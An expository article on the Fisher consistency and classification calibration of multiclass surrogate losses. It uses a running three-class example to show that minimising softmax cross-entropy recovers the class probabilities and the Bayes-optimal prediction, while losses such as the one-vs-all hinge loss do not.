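# Fisher consistency of multiclass surrogate losses: when minimising softmax cross-entropy also minimises zero-one error

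## Zero-one error, surrogate losses and Fisher consistency

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is usually judged by the share of inputs it gets wrong. That share is very hard to minimise directly, so training instead minimises a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. The most common surrogate for neural networks is softmax cross-entropy, which converts the network's outputs into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

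A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent if its exact minimiser under the true data distribution makes as few errors as any classifier can. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) trace a learned classifier's errors to the finite sample, the limited set of functions the learner can choose from, and the use of a surrogate, which is the only one of the three that Fisher consistency concerns.

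### The Bayes classifier

Let X be a random input and Y its label, one of K classes. The same input can have different labels, for example because a photograph is blurred or two annotators disagree. The class probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_K) are the chances of each label at a fixed input x. A model, which is not given p, outputs K real-valued scores s (also called logits) and predicts the class with the highest score (the argmax). Adding the same constant to every score leaves the prediction unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. The theory usually allows for the worst rule for breaking ties.

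The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over the distribution, the zero-one error, is the probability of a wrong prediction. At a fixed input, predicting class k is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ, so the best choice is a most probable class. The Bayes classifier makes this choice at every input and therefore has the lowest possible error. In *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, Tewari and Bartlett (2007) write this error as the average of 1 − maxₖ pₖ over inputs.

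Suppose three classes have probabilities p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) at some input. Predicting class 1 is wrong 55% of the time, class 2 63% and class 3 82%. The best achievable error at this input is therefore 0.55, and no larger model or data set can lower it. A classifier that picks class 2 has an excess error of 0.08, and one that picks class 3 has an excess error of 0.27. *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (Lin, 2001) uses the Bayes error as the benchmark because an error rate of 0.2 may be excellent where classes overlap heavily and very poor where they are nearly separate. Class 1 is the best prediction here even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. That cannot happen with two classes, because the more probable class always has more than half the probability.

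### Why training uses a surrogate

Zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere. The scores (2.0, 1.9, 0) and (9, 1, 0) produce the same prediction and so the same loss, and a small change to any of these numbers leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is zero wherever it exists, and the loss can jump where two scores tie for first place. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that the stochastic gradient method "fails entirely" on this objective. A usable training loss must at least not be piecewise constant in the model's outputs, and the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) starts its treatment of surrogates from this requirement.

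Flatness rules out gradient methods but not other algorithms. The stronger obstacle is computational, and it already appears for linear classifiers, which split the input space with a flat boundary. If some linear rule labels every example correctly, finding one is easy. If none does, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Early results showed that it is NP-hard even to guarantee 261/262 of the best achievable number of correct labels, and later work lowered the fraction to 84/85 and then to just above one half. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proved a still stronger result: even if a simple "and" of a few yes/no features fits 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear rule that is right on 51% of them. A rule that ignores the input gets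 50%.

*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He, 2023) gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N examples in D dimensions. With a thousand examples and ten dimensions, that is on the order of 10³³ steps. The hardness proofs use contrived inputs, but the problem can also be hard on well-behaved ones. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, took inputs from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, left the labels arbitrary, and considered only boundaries through the origin. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best such boundary, for any c > 0. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem on which much of modern cryptography rests, takes nearly exponential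 time to solve.

A convex surrogate avoids this search because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. If the scores are linear in the model's parameters, the average surrogate loss is convex in those parameters, and standard methods can minimise it efficiently. A neural network's scores are not linear in its weights, so this guarantee does not hold, though the loss still provides a useful gradient. Bartlett and colleagues also point to a statistical benefit. For some very rich sets of functions, one can bound the error of the function that minimises a surrogate on a sample, but no such bound holds for the function that minimises the zero-one loss.

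Surrogates therefore began as what Zhang, in *An Infinity-sample Theory for Multi-category Large Margin Classification*, describes as a compromise to avoid computational difficulties. The usual defence was that the surrogate is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so reducing it also reduces the error. Lin objected that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the original function, especially when the bound is loose. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) give a small example in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*. With one input and two classes of probability 0.7 and 0.3, the lowest possible error is 0.3, but the lowest possible value of the hinge loss, the surrogate used in support vector machines, is 0.6. For a classifier that reaches this minimum, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 0.6, which is worse than guessing. The classifier is in fact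 optimal, but proving this requires a different argument.

### One problem at each input

Write L(s, k) for the surrogate loss when the scores are s and the label is k. The expected loss of a scoring function is an average over inputs and labels together, and one can take the average over labels first:

E[L(s(X), Y)] = E_X[ Σₖ pₖ(X) L(s(X), k) ].

The inner sum is the conditional risk, the expected loss of one score vector at one input. If the scoring function is unrestricted, so that its value at one input places no limit on its value at another, the conditional risk can be minimised separately at each input. The smallest possible overall risk is then the average of the smallest possible conditional risks. The amount by which the overall risk exceeds this minimum is an average of non-negative excesses, one per input, so it is zero only if the excess is zero at almost every input.

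Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, prove that a surrogate is Fisher consistent exactly when, for every vector p of K class probabilities, every score vector that minimises the conditional risk gives a most probable class the highest score. If this condition holds, minimising the conditional risk separately at each input gives a Bayes classifier. If it fails for some p, a model that outputs the offending scores everywhere minimises the surrogate risk on a distribution with class probabilities p at every input, but makes more errors than a Bayes classifier. One such p is therefore enough to show that a loss is inconsistent, and (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) is enough for several popular losses.

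The argument depends on the scoring function being unrestricted. A linear model, or a penalty that keeps the function smooth, makes the scores at different inputs depend on each other. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that consistency can then fail even with two classes and a restricted set that contains the optimal predictor. For linear rules, the surrogate problem is easy to solve but its solution need not be the best linear rule, so convex surrogates do not contradict the hardness results. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues that, for linear rules with normally distributed inputs and a best achievable error of opt, no convex, monotone surrogate can guarantee an error of smaller order than opt·√log(1/opt).

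### The test for two classes

With labels +1 and −1, a single score f is enough, and the prediction is its sign. The product yf, called the margin, is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Many two-class methods use a loss φ(yf) that depends only on the margin. If η is the probability of label +1, the conditional risk is

C(f) = ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f).

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex margin loss φ for binary classification is Fisher consistent for zero-one error if and only if φ is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative.

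The proof of sufficiency uses the slope of C at f = 0, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). When η is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so C is lower at small positive scores than at zero. Because C is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at zero, so it is higher at every negative score than at zero. Any minimiser must therefore be positive, which is the correct sign. The case of η below one half is symmetric.

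The result fails without differentiability. Bartlett and colleagues give the example φ(t) = e^(−2t) for t ≤ 0 and e^(−t) for t > 0, which has a corner at zero. To compare this loss with standard ones, we drop class 3 from the running example and rescale the other two probabilities, which gives η = 0.45/0.82 ≈ 0.549.

| Margin loss φ(t) | Slope at zero | Minimising score | At η = 0.549 |
|---|---|---|---|
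| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−t)) | −1/2 | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.196 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | −1 | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.098 |
| Hinge, max(1 − t, 0) | −1 | +1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | 1 |
| Exponential with a corner | −2 on the left, −1 on the right | 0 for η from ⅓ to ⅔ | 0 |

For the last loss, raising f slightly above zero lowers the expected loss by η per unit through the +1 label and raises it by 2(1 − η) per unit through the −1 label. The increase is larger until η passes two thirds. By symmetry, lowering f below zero doesn't help until η falls below one third, so the minimum is at zero for every η between these values. The best score is therefore the same for η = 0.4 and η = 0.6, and no decision rule based on it can distinguish the two. This loss is strictly convex, decreasing, and nowhere below the zero-one loss, which supports Lin's complaint about upper bounds.

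Tewari and Bartlett explain the failure geometrically by plotting the points (φ(f), φ(−f)) for all f. Minimising the conditional risk means sliding a straight line, whose tilt depends on η, until it touches this curve. Where a smooth curve crosses the diagonal, only the line for η = ½ touches it. If the curve has a corner there, lines for values of η above and below ½ touch the same point.

Convexity is convenient for this test but not necessary for consistency. Lin showed that, wherever a minimiser exists, a margin loss φ is Fisher consistent if φ(z) < φ(−z) for every z > 0 and φ′(0) exists and is nonzero. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) credits Scott (2012) with a version for unequal costs, where one kind of mistake matters more than the other. That version also needs only derivatives at zero.

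### More than two classes

The one-line check on φ does not carry over to three or more classes. Tewari and Bartlett found that many natural extensions of good two-class methods are inconsistent. One such extension trains a separate yes/no classifier for each class, "this class or any other", and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the class probabilities are (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). With the logistic loss, the minimising scores are the three log-odds, about −0.20, −0.53 and −1.52, so the prediction is class 1, which is correct. With the hinge loss, every minimising score is −1 because each class has probability below one half. The scores tie, so the argmax may be any class, including class 3, which is wrong 82% of the time. Both losses pass the two-class test, but only the logistic loss remains consistent under this extension. Zhang proved that a different extension preserves consistency.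 It sums φ(−sⱼ) over the wrong classes j and requires the K scores to sum to zero. Any convex φ that is bounded below and has a negative slope at zero then gives a consistent loss. Multiclass surrogates built in other ways need a more general test.

### Where the name comes from, and two meanings of "calibrated"

Fisher (1922) called a statistic consistent if it equals the parameter of interest when calculated from the whole population instead of a sample. The sample mean is consistent in this sense, because the mean of the whole population is the population mean. Lin applied the idea to classification in a technical report that appeared as a journal article in 2004. Since the target in classification is a decision rather than a parameter, he required only that the population minimiser of the loss have the same sign as the Bayes rule.

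Other names for Fisher consistency soon followed. Zhang's *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (2004) extended the analysis to many classes, and later authors call his condition "infinite-sample consistency". Bartlett and colleagues introduced "classification-calibrated", which many papers, including Ávila Pires and Szepesvári's, use interchangeably with "Fisher consistent".

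Fisher consistency and classification calibration can differ when the conditional risk has no minimiser. The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(t), for example, keeps falling as the score grows and never reaches its infimum, so a condition on every minimiser holds trivially. Classification calibration covers such cases by requiring the conditional risk of scores that pick a less probable class to stay bounded away from the infimum. For multiclass losses, this stricter condition is the one that guarantees convergence to the Bayes error.

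Neither term refers to confidence calibration, the more familiar sense of the word. A model has calibrated confidence if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Confidence calibration is a property of a trained model's predicted probabilities, whereas classification calibration is a property of a loss. The hinge loss is classification calibrated for two classes, but its minimising score is +1 whether η is 0.55 or 0.99, so the score does not indicate confidence. Conversely, a model that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of each class has perfectly calibrated confidence, but its error can be far above the Bayes classifier's.

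## Why softmax cross-entropy recovers the most probable class

The conditional risk of softmax cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the true class probabilities, so the scores do not affect it. The second is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Minimising the risk therefore recovers the true probabilities, and the class with the highest score is then the most probable class.

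### Softmax and cross-entropy

Softmax turns K scores into K positive numbers that sum to one:

qₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so q does not change. A higher score always means a higher probability. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) calls this property strict order preservation. The class with the highest score therefore also has the highest probability under q.

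The cross-entropy loss for label k is −log qₖ, which is the same as

L(s, k) = −sₖ + log Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Softmax turns the scores (2.0, 1.9, 0) into q ≈ (0.49, 0.44, 0.07), so the loss is 0.71 if the label is class 1, 0.81 if it is class 2 and 2.71 if it is class 3. Minimising the sum of these losses over a data set is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that makes the observed labels most probable.

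### Entropy plus divergence

At a fixed input with class probabilities p, the conditional risk is the loss averaged over the labels:

C(s) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ.

Adding and subtracting log pₖ inside the sum changes nothing:

C(s) = Σₖ pₖ (−log pₖ + log pₖ − log qₖ).

Grouping the terms gives

C(s) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first sum, H(p), is the Shannon entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second, D(p‖q), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q. Classes with probability zero contribute nothing to either sum.

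The divergence is never negative because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = qₖ/pₖ and summing over the classes with positive probability gives

−D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the pₖ in this sum add up to one and the qₖ add up to at most one. Equality holds throughout only if qₖ = pₖ for every class. The smallest possible conditional risk is therefore H(p), and scores reach it only if their softmax is p.

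If every class has positive probability, solving e^(sₖ)/Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) = pₖ for the scores gives

sₖ = log pₖ + c,

where c can be any number and can differ from one input to the next. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the scores have the same order as the probabilities, and the argmax of s is the argmax of p. Two classes tie for the highest score only if they tie for the highest probability, in which case either prediction is optimal. The rule for breaking ties therefore does not matter at the minimum.

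For p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and c = 0, the minimising scores are about (−0.80, −0.99, −1.71) and the minimum risk is about 1.036 nats. The first two scores differ by log(0.45/0.37) ≈ 0.196. Dropping class 3 and minimising the two-class logistic loss gives a score of the same value. Under cross-entropy, the optimal gap between two classes' scores depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

| Scores | Softmax probabilities | Conditional risk | Excess over 1.036 | Prediction | Chance of error |
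|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.80, −0.99, −1.71) | (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) | 1.036 | 0 | class 1 | 0.55 |
| (0, 0.1, −0.7) | (0.38, 0.42, 0.19) | 1.045 | 0.009 | class 2 | 0.63 |
| (2.0, 1.9, 0) | (0.49, 0.44, 0.07) | 1.110 | 0.074 | class 1 | 0.55 |
| (9, 1, 0) | (0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001) | 4.580 | 3.545 | class 1 | 0.55 |

The scores in the second row have a lower cross-entropy than those in the third but give a worse prediction. So away from the minimum, a lower cross-entropy does not always mean a lower error. The scores in the last row give the best possible prediction but have a very high cross-entropy, because they assign almost no probability to two classes that together occur 55% of the time.

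The derivative of the conditional risk with respect to sₖ is qₖ − pₖ, so a gradient step raises the score of any class that the model underestimates. Starting from equal scores in the running example, the derivatives are about (−0.117, −0.037, 0.153), so the score of class 1 rises fastest. Pu and colleagues note that the matrix of second derivatives has rank K − 1 and that the risk is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every score. The conditional risk is therefore convex in the scores and curves upwards in every direction that changes the softmax probabilities.

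### When a class has probability zero

The formula sₖ = log pₖ + c fails if some pₖ is zero, because softmax never outputs exactly zero for a finite score. For p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), the entropy is about 0.673, and the scores (log 0.6, log 0.4, −t) have a conditional risk of 0.673 + log(1 + e^(−t)). The excess over the entropy is 0.313 at t = 1, 0.0067 at t = 5 and 0.00005 at t = 10, and it is positive for every finite t. No finite score vector minimises the conditional risk, so the relevant condition at this p is classification calibration.

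Cross-entropy still ranks the classes correctly in this case. If the excess of a sequence of score vectors tends to zero, so does D(p‖q), and q tends to (0.6, 0.4, 0). Eventually q₁ is larger than q₂ and q₃, so class 1 has the highest score. If class 2 scores at least as high as class 1, then q₁ is at most one half and the excess is above log 2 − 0.673 ≈ 0.020. With some other surrogates, when a class has probability zero, a sequence of scores can approach the minimum loss while picking the wrong class.

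Zhang's general condition for consistency allows scores of plus or minus infinity but requires the loss to be continuous there, and softmax cross-entropy is not. For example, the scores (t, t − 1, 0) and (t, t + 1, 0) both tend to (∞, ∞, 0) as t grows, but the loss for label 1 tends to 0.313 along the first sequence and 1.313 along the second. Zhang therefore subtracts the highest score from every score, which changes neither the prediction nor the loss. The top score is then always zero and the others lie between −∞ and 0, so the sum Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) stays between 1 and K and the discontinuity disappears.

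With this convention a minimiser always exists. It is (0, −0.196, −0.916) for the running example and (0, −0.405, −∞) for p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), where the infinite loss on class 3 contributes zero to the risk because that class never occurs. The score vectors that have a top score of zero and give it to a less probable class form a closed set, meaning it contains all its limits. None of them is a minimiser, so their conditional risk exceeds H(p) by at least a fixed positive amount. Cross-entropy is therefore classification calibrated as well as Fisher consistent.

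### Strict propriety

Cross-entropy recovers the whole vector p, although the prediction depends only on which entry is largest. A loss on predicted probabilities is called proper if predicting the true vector p minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if p is the only minimiser. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit the first clear general statement to McCarthy in 1956. This literature calls such a loss a "scoring rule", a term unrelated to the scores s.

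Every proper loss has its own version of the identity above, in which the entropy is the expected loss of predicting p when p is true and the divergence is the extra expected loss from predicting q instead. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, derive the entropy and divergence for several losses. For the squared error Σⱼ(1[j = k] − qⱼ)², where 1[j = k] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the entropy is 1 − Σₖ pₖ² and the divergence is the squared distance between p and q. They also show that any strictly convex function of the probability vector generates a strictly proper loss.

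The zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. In the running example, the predictions (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both have an expected zero-one loss of 0.55.

A loss can lead to the right class even if it isn't proper. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) gives the absolute loss as an example of an improper loss. It is the sum of the absolute differences between q and the one-hot label, the vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, which equals 2(1 − qₖ) when the true class is k. In the running example, the average loss is 1.256 for predicting the true vector p and 1.10 for predicting (1, 0, 0). The minimiser therefore puts all the probability on class 1, which is the most probable class, but gives no information about how probable that class is.

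Williamson and colleagues call propriety "stronger than one needs" for someone who only wants a class label. They prove that a continuous loss is strictly proper exactly when it gives the right decision for every set of positive misclassification costs, and equal costs are only one such set. When the costs differ, the best prediction is the class with the highest probability after multiplying each probability by the cost of missing that class. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, and missing class 3 costs three times as much as missing class 1 or class 2, the weighted values are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.54, and the best prediction is class 3. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) contains the two-class version, in which each set of costs corresponds to a different threshold on the probability of the positive class.

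The scores that minimise softmax cross-entropy rank all K classes by probability, so the k highest-scoring classes are also the k most probable. Pu and colleagues show that the loss is calibrated for every k in top-k classification, where a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the k listed.

### Two other losses that recover the probabilities

Cross-entropy is not the only common loss with this property. Zhang derives several such losses from one formula:

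L(s, k) = −sₖ + F(Σⱼ t(sⱼ)).

The loss −s_y + F(Σₖ t(sₖ)), where y is the true class, is softmax cross-entropy when t(u) = e^u and F(u) = log u. If F(u) = u instead, the conditional risk becomes Σₖ [t(sₖ) − pₖsₖ], where pₖ is the probability of class k given the input. Each score can then be minimised separately, and a minimising score satisfies t′(sₖ) = pₖ. If t′ is strictly increasing, a more probable class always gets a higher score.

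Choosing t(u) = u²/2 gives half the squared error between the scores and the one-hot label, up to a constant. Since t′(u) = u, the minimiser is sₖ = pₖ. Expanding the square confirms this, because the conditional risk of the full squared error is

Σₖ (sₖ − pₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ pₖ².

The scores need not be positive or sum to one during training, but at the minimum they do.

Choosing t(u) = log(1 + e^u) gives the one-vs-all logistic loss, which uses one yes/no classifier per class. This follows from the identity log(1 + e^(−u)) = log(1 + e^u) − u. Here t′(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so solving t′(sₖ) = pₖ gives the log-odds sₖ = log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)). Because the K problems are separate, the K estimated probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one only at the exact minimum.

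| Loss | Minimising scores | Running example | Function that recovers pₖ | Minimum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | log pₖ + c | (−0.80, −0.99, −1.71) | softmax | 1.036 |
| Squared error | pₖ | (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) | none needed | 0.628 |
| One-vs-all logistic | log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)) | (−0.20, −0.53, −1.52) | 1/(1 + e^(−sₖ)) | 1.818 |

All three losses lead to class 1. Their minimum risks are on different scales, so the lower number for squared error does not make it the better loss.

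Williamson and colleagues describe losses of this kind as composite, meaning that they combine a proper loss on probabilities with a link, an invertible function between probabilities and scores. The proper loss determines the minimiser, while the link affects whether the loss is convex and therefore how easy it is to minimise. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) describes the logistic loss the same way, with 1/(1 + e^(−u)) as the inverse link.

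Using the wrong inverse link preserves the prediction but distorts the probabilities. Applying softmax to the scores that minimise squared error gives about (0.37, 0.34, 0.28) instead of the true probabilities (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), and applying it to the scores that minimise the one-vs-all loss gives about (0.50, 0.36, 0.14). *Calm Composite Losses* identifies several losses for which the usual way of turning outputs into probabilities gives wrong values, although a different link recovers the true ones.

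The losses also differ when a class has probability zero. The squared-error minimiser gives that class a score of zero, whereas its logistic score goes to minus infinity, as in cross-entropy. Zhang considers it an advantage that some of the alternatives can represent zero probabilities directly, because probabilities near zero can make maximum likelihood sensitive to rare labels. For example, a single label that the model gave a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total cross-entropy.

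### What the derivation proves

Averaging the identity over inputs gives the population risk, the expected loss under the true distribution:

E[L(s(X), Y)] = E[H(p(X))] + E[D(p(X)‖q(X))].

The excess risk of cross-entropy is thus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. It is zero only if the two agree everywhere except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Waghmare and Ziegel state the corresponding theorem for all strictly proper losses and prove the converse, that a loss whose population minimiser is always the true conditional distribution must be strictly proper.

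The result for zero-one error follows from a theorem of Zhang's. For any joint distribution of inputs and labels, if the population cross-entropy of a sequence of scoring functions approaches its smallest possible value, their zero-one error approaches the Bayes error. His proof begins by showing that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, the same for every p, with the following property. Scores that pick a class whose probability is at least ε below the highest have a conditional excess of at least δ. Inputs where this happens can make up a share of at most (excess risk)/δ of the distribution, and the zero-one excess at any input is at most 1. Therefore

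excess zero-one error ≤ ε + (excess cross-entropy)/δ.

As the excess cross-entropy tends to zero, the bound falls to ε, which can be arbitrarily small. The proof does not give a value for δ, so we cannot tell from it how much error a particular excess cross-entropy allows.

The theorem holds for any distribution, even if the classes overlap heavily, their probabilities change abruptly from one input to the next, or some of those probabilities are zero. It does require minimising over all measurable scoring functions, so it does not cover minimising over only linear models or networks of a fixed size. Measurability is a technical condition that makes the expectations well defined, and it excludes no function used in practice.

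The risk must also be the population risk. In a training set where every input occurs once, the recorded label has an empirical probability of one, and a sufficiently flexible model can drive its training loss towards zero by giving that label a very high score. At an input with class probabilities (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), such a model predicts class 3 if that was the recorded label, which has probability 0.18. Averaged over the possible recorded labels, its probability of error on a fresh label is 1 − Σₖ pₖ² ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the Bayes classifier.

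## The general test for multiclass consistency

The argument for cross-entropy relied on a formula for the minimising scores. Many surrogates have no such formula, and some have no minimiser at all. Classification calibration is a condition defined for all of them.

### The definition

As before, C(s) = Σₖ pₖ L(s, k) is the conditional risk of the scores s at class probabilities p. A loss is classification calibrated if, for every p and every class y with p_y < maxₖ pₖ,

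inf { C(s) : s_y = maxₖ sₖ } > inf C(s).

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which exists even when no scores attain it. Wang and Scott (2023), in *On Classification-Calibration of Gamma-Phi Losses*, use this form of the definition and credit it to Zhang. If the two sides are equal for some y, then scores that rank y highest can bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its infimum, so a low surrogate risk does not rule out the wrong prediction.

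At p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), the smallest conditional risks for three losses from the earlier sections are:

| Loss | Class 1 on top | Class 2 on top | Class 3 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 1.036 | 1.040 | 1.099 |
| One-vs-all logistic | 1.818 | 1.825 | 1.910 |
| One-vs-all hinge | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under cross-entropy, the best scores with class 2 on top have softmax probabilities (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), with classes 1 and 2 splitting their combined probability equally. With class 3 on top, the best scores are all equal. Both choices have a higher expected loss than the overall minimum, as the definition requires. For the one-vs-all hinge loss, the overall minimum and the minima with class 2 or class 3 on top are the same, because every minimising score is −1 and the classes tie. This loss is therefore not calibrated. Proving that a loss is calibrated means checking every p,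 including those with zero entries.

### Why calibration is equivalent to consistency

Tewari and Bartlett proved that a loss is classification calibrated if and only if, for every data distribution, the zero-one error of a sequence of learned functions converges to the Bayes error whenever their surrogate risk converges to its minimum. Zhang's theorem covers only the direction from calibration to convergence. Wang and Scott wrote out a short proof that his condition is also necessary.

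The forward direction uses the inequality with ε and δ already given for cross-entropy, where δ is a lower bound on the surrogate excess of any scores that pick a class at least ε less probable than the best. The inequality holds for any calibrated loss as long as one δ works for every p. The definition of calibration only guarantees a positive gap at each p separately, so the proof must also show that these gaps cannot shrink to zero as p varies.

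Zhang argues by contradiction. Suppose that for some ε no δ works. Then there is a sequence of pairs of probability and score vectors in which the top-scoring class is always at least ε less probable than the most probable class, while the conditional excess tends to zero. Since there are only K classes, some class y is on top infinitely often. The probability vectors lie in a closed and bounded set, so they converge to some p along a subsequence of these terms. At this p, class y is still at least ε less probable than the best class, yet scores with y on top have conditional risk approaching the minimum, which contradicts the definition.

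The last step needs care because the scores may grow without limit. Zhang allows infinite scores, as he did for cross-entropy, whereas Tewari and Bartlett keep the scores finite and work with the losses. If a class has positive probability at the limiting p, its loss must stay bounded along the sequence, or the risk would be unbounded. Replacing the varying probabilities with their limits therefore changes these classes' contribution to the risk by an amount that tends to zero. The remaining classes have zero probability at the limit, and dropping them can only lower the risk. The minimum risk is continuous in p, so the contradiction follows.

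For the converse, suppose the strict inequality fails for some p and y. As in the construction for exact minimisers, Wang and Scott take a distribution with class probabilities p at every input. They then choose a sequence of scores whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum while y keeps the highest score. The error stays at 1 − p_y, above the Bayes error.

That argument picks the bad functions by hand, but Tewari and Bartlett show that an algorithm trained on data can also select them. For each sample size n, they construct a set of candidate functions that contains one bad function with a very small surrogate excess δₙ. Every other candidate has a conditional excess above 4δₙ at every input. If δₙ shrinks slowly enough, sampling noise is smaller than this gap, and the function with the lowest average training loss is the bad one with probability tending to one.

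### The geometry of the loss vectors

Calibration is a statement about all p and all sequences of scores, which makes it hard to check directly. Tewari and Bartlett turn it into a question about the shape of a set:

1. For each score vector s, compute the loss for each of the K possible labels, and plot the K numbers as a point z = (L(s, 1), …, L(s, K)).
2. Take the convex hull of all these points, which adds every weighted average of them. The result can be called the loss region.
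3. For a given p, the conditional risk of a point is Σₖ pₖzₖ. Points with equal risk lie on a flat plane perpendicular to p, so minimising the risk means sliding this plane up from the origin until it touches the region.

Adding the weighted averages does not lower the minimum risk, because an average of points never has lower risk than the best of them. If the plane perpendicular to p touches the region at z, then p is a supporting direction at z. A point can have several supporting directions, in which case the same losses are optimal for several probability vectors.

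For softmax cross-entropy, zₖ = −log qₖ, so the points satisfy Σₖ e^(−zₖ) = 1 and the loss region is the set where this sum is at most 1. Its boundary is smooth, so the only supporting direction at a boundary point is (e^(−z₁), …, e^(−z_K)), the model's probability vector q. The point (0.80, 0.99, 1.71) is therefore optimal for p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and for no other vector. This agrees with the derivation by entropy and divergence.

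With two classes, the region can be drawn in the plane, with the loss for label +1 on the horizontal axis and the loss for label −1 on the vertical axis. For the squared hinge loss φ(t) = max(1 − t, 0)², the point (φ(f), φ(−f)) moves along a smooth curve from (4, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 4) as the score f rises from −1 to 1. The line for equal probabilities touches the curve at (1, 1), on the diagonal. The line for η = 0.549, the value from the running example with class 3 removed, touches it at about (0.81, 1.20), above the diagonal, where label +1 has the smaller loss.

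The exponential loss with a corner, from the first section, is inconsistent because its curve has a kink at this diagonal point, where the two losses are equal.

A kink away from the diagonal does not break consistency. For the ordinary hinge loss, the relevant part of the curve is a straight segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), with kinks at its ends. Lines for every η from ½ to 1 touch the end (0, 2), where label +1 has the smaller loss, and +1 is the correct prediction for all these values of η.

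### Predicting the class with the smallest loss

The definition above fixes the decision rule as the argmax of the scores, while Tewari and Bartlett's definition allows any rule that maps the loss vector z to a class. A loss treats all classes alike if swapping two coordinates of any point in the loss region gives another point in the region. Tewari and Bartlett show that for such a loss, if some rule works, then predicting the class with the smallest loss also works, however ties are broken.

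For cross-entropy, the class with the smallest loss is the class with the highest score, because L(s, k) is −sₖ plus a term that is the same for every label. The two rules agree for any loss in which a higher score never means a higher loss. Otherwise they can disagree. In two classes, the loss φ(t) = max(1 + t, 0)² produces the same curve of loss vectors as the squared hinge loss, but each point corresponds to the opposite score. The smallest-loss rule still picks the right class, but the sign of the score picks the wrong one whenever the classes are not equally likely. Such a loss is calibrated in Tewari and Bartlett's sense but not in the sense defined at the start of this section.

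### Admissibility

Tewari and Bartlett call a loss region admissible if, at every boundary point z and for every supporting direction p at z, each class with the smallest loss in z is a most probable class under p. In symbols,

argmin(z) ⊆ argmax(p).

The one-vs-all hinge loss violates this condition. When all three scores are −1, the loss is 2 for every label, so z = (2, 2, 2) and all three classes tie for the smallest loss. The supporting directions at this z are the probability vectors with no entry above ½. One of them is (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), under which class 1 is the single most probable class.

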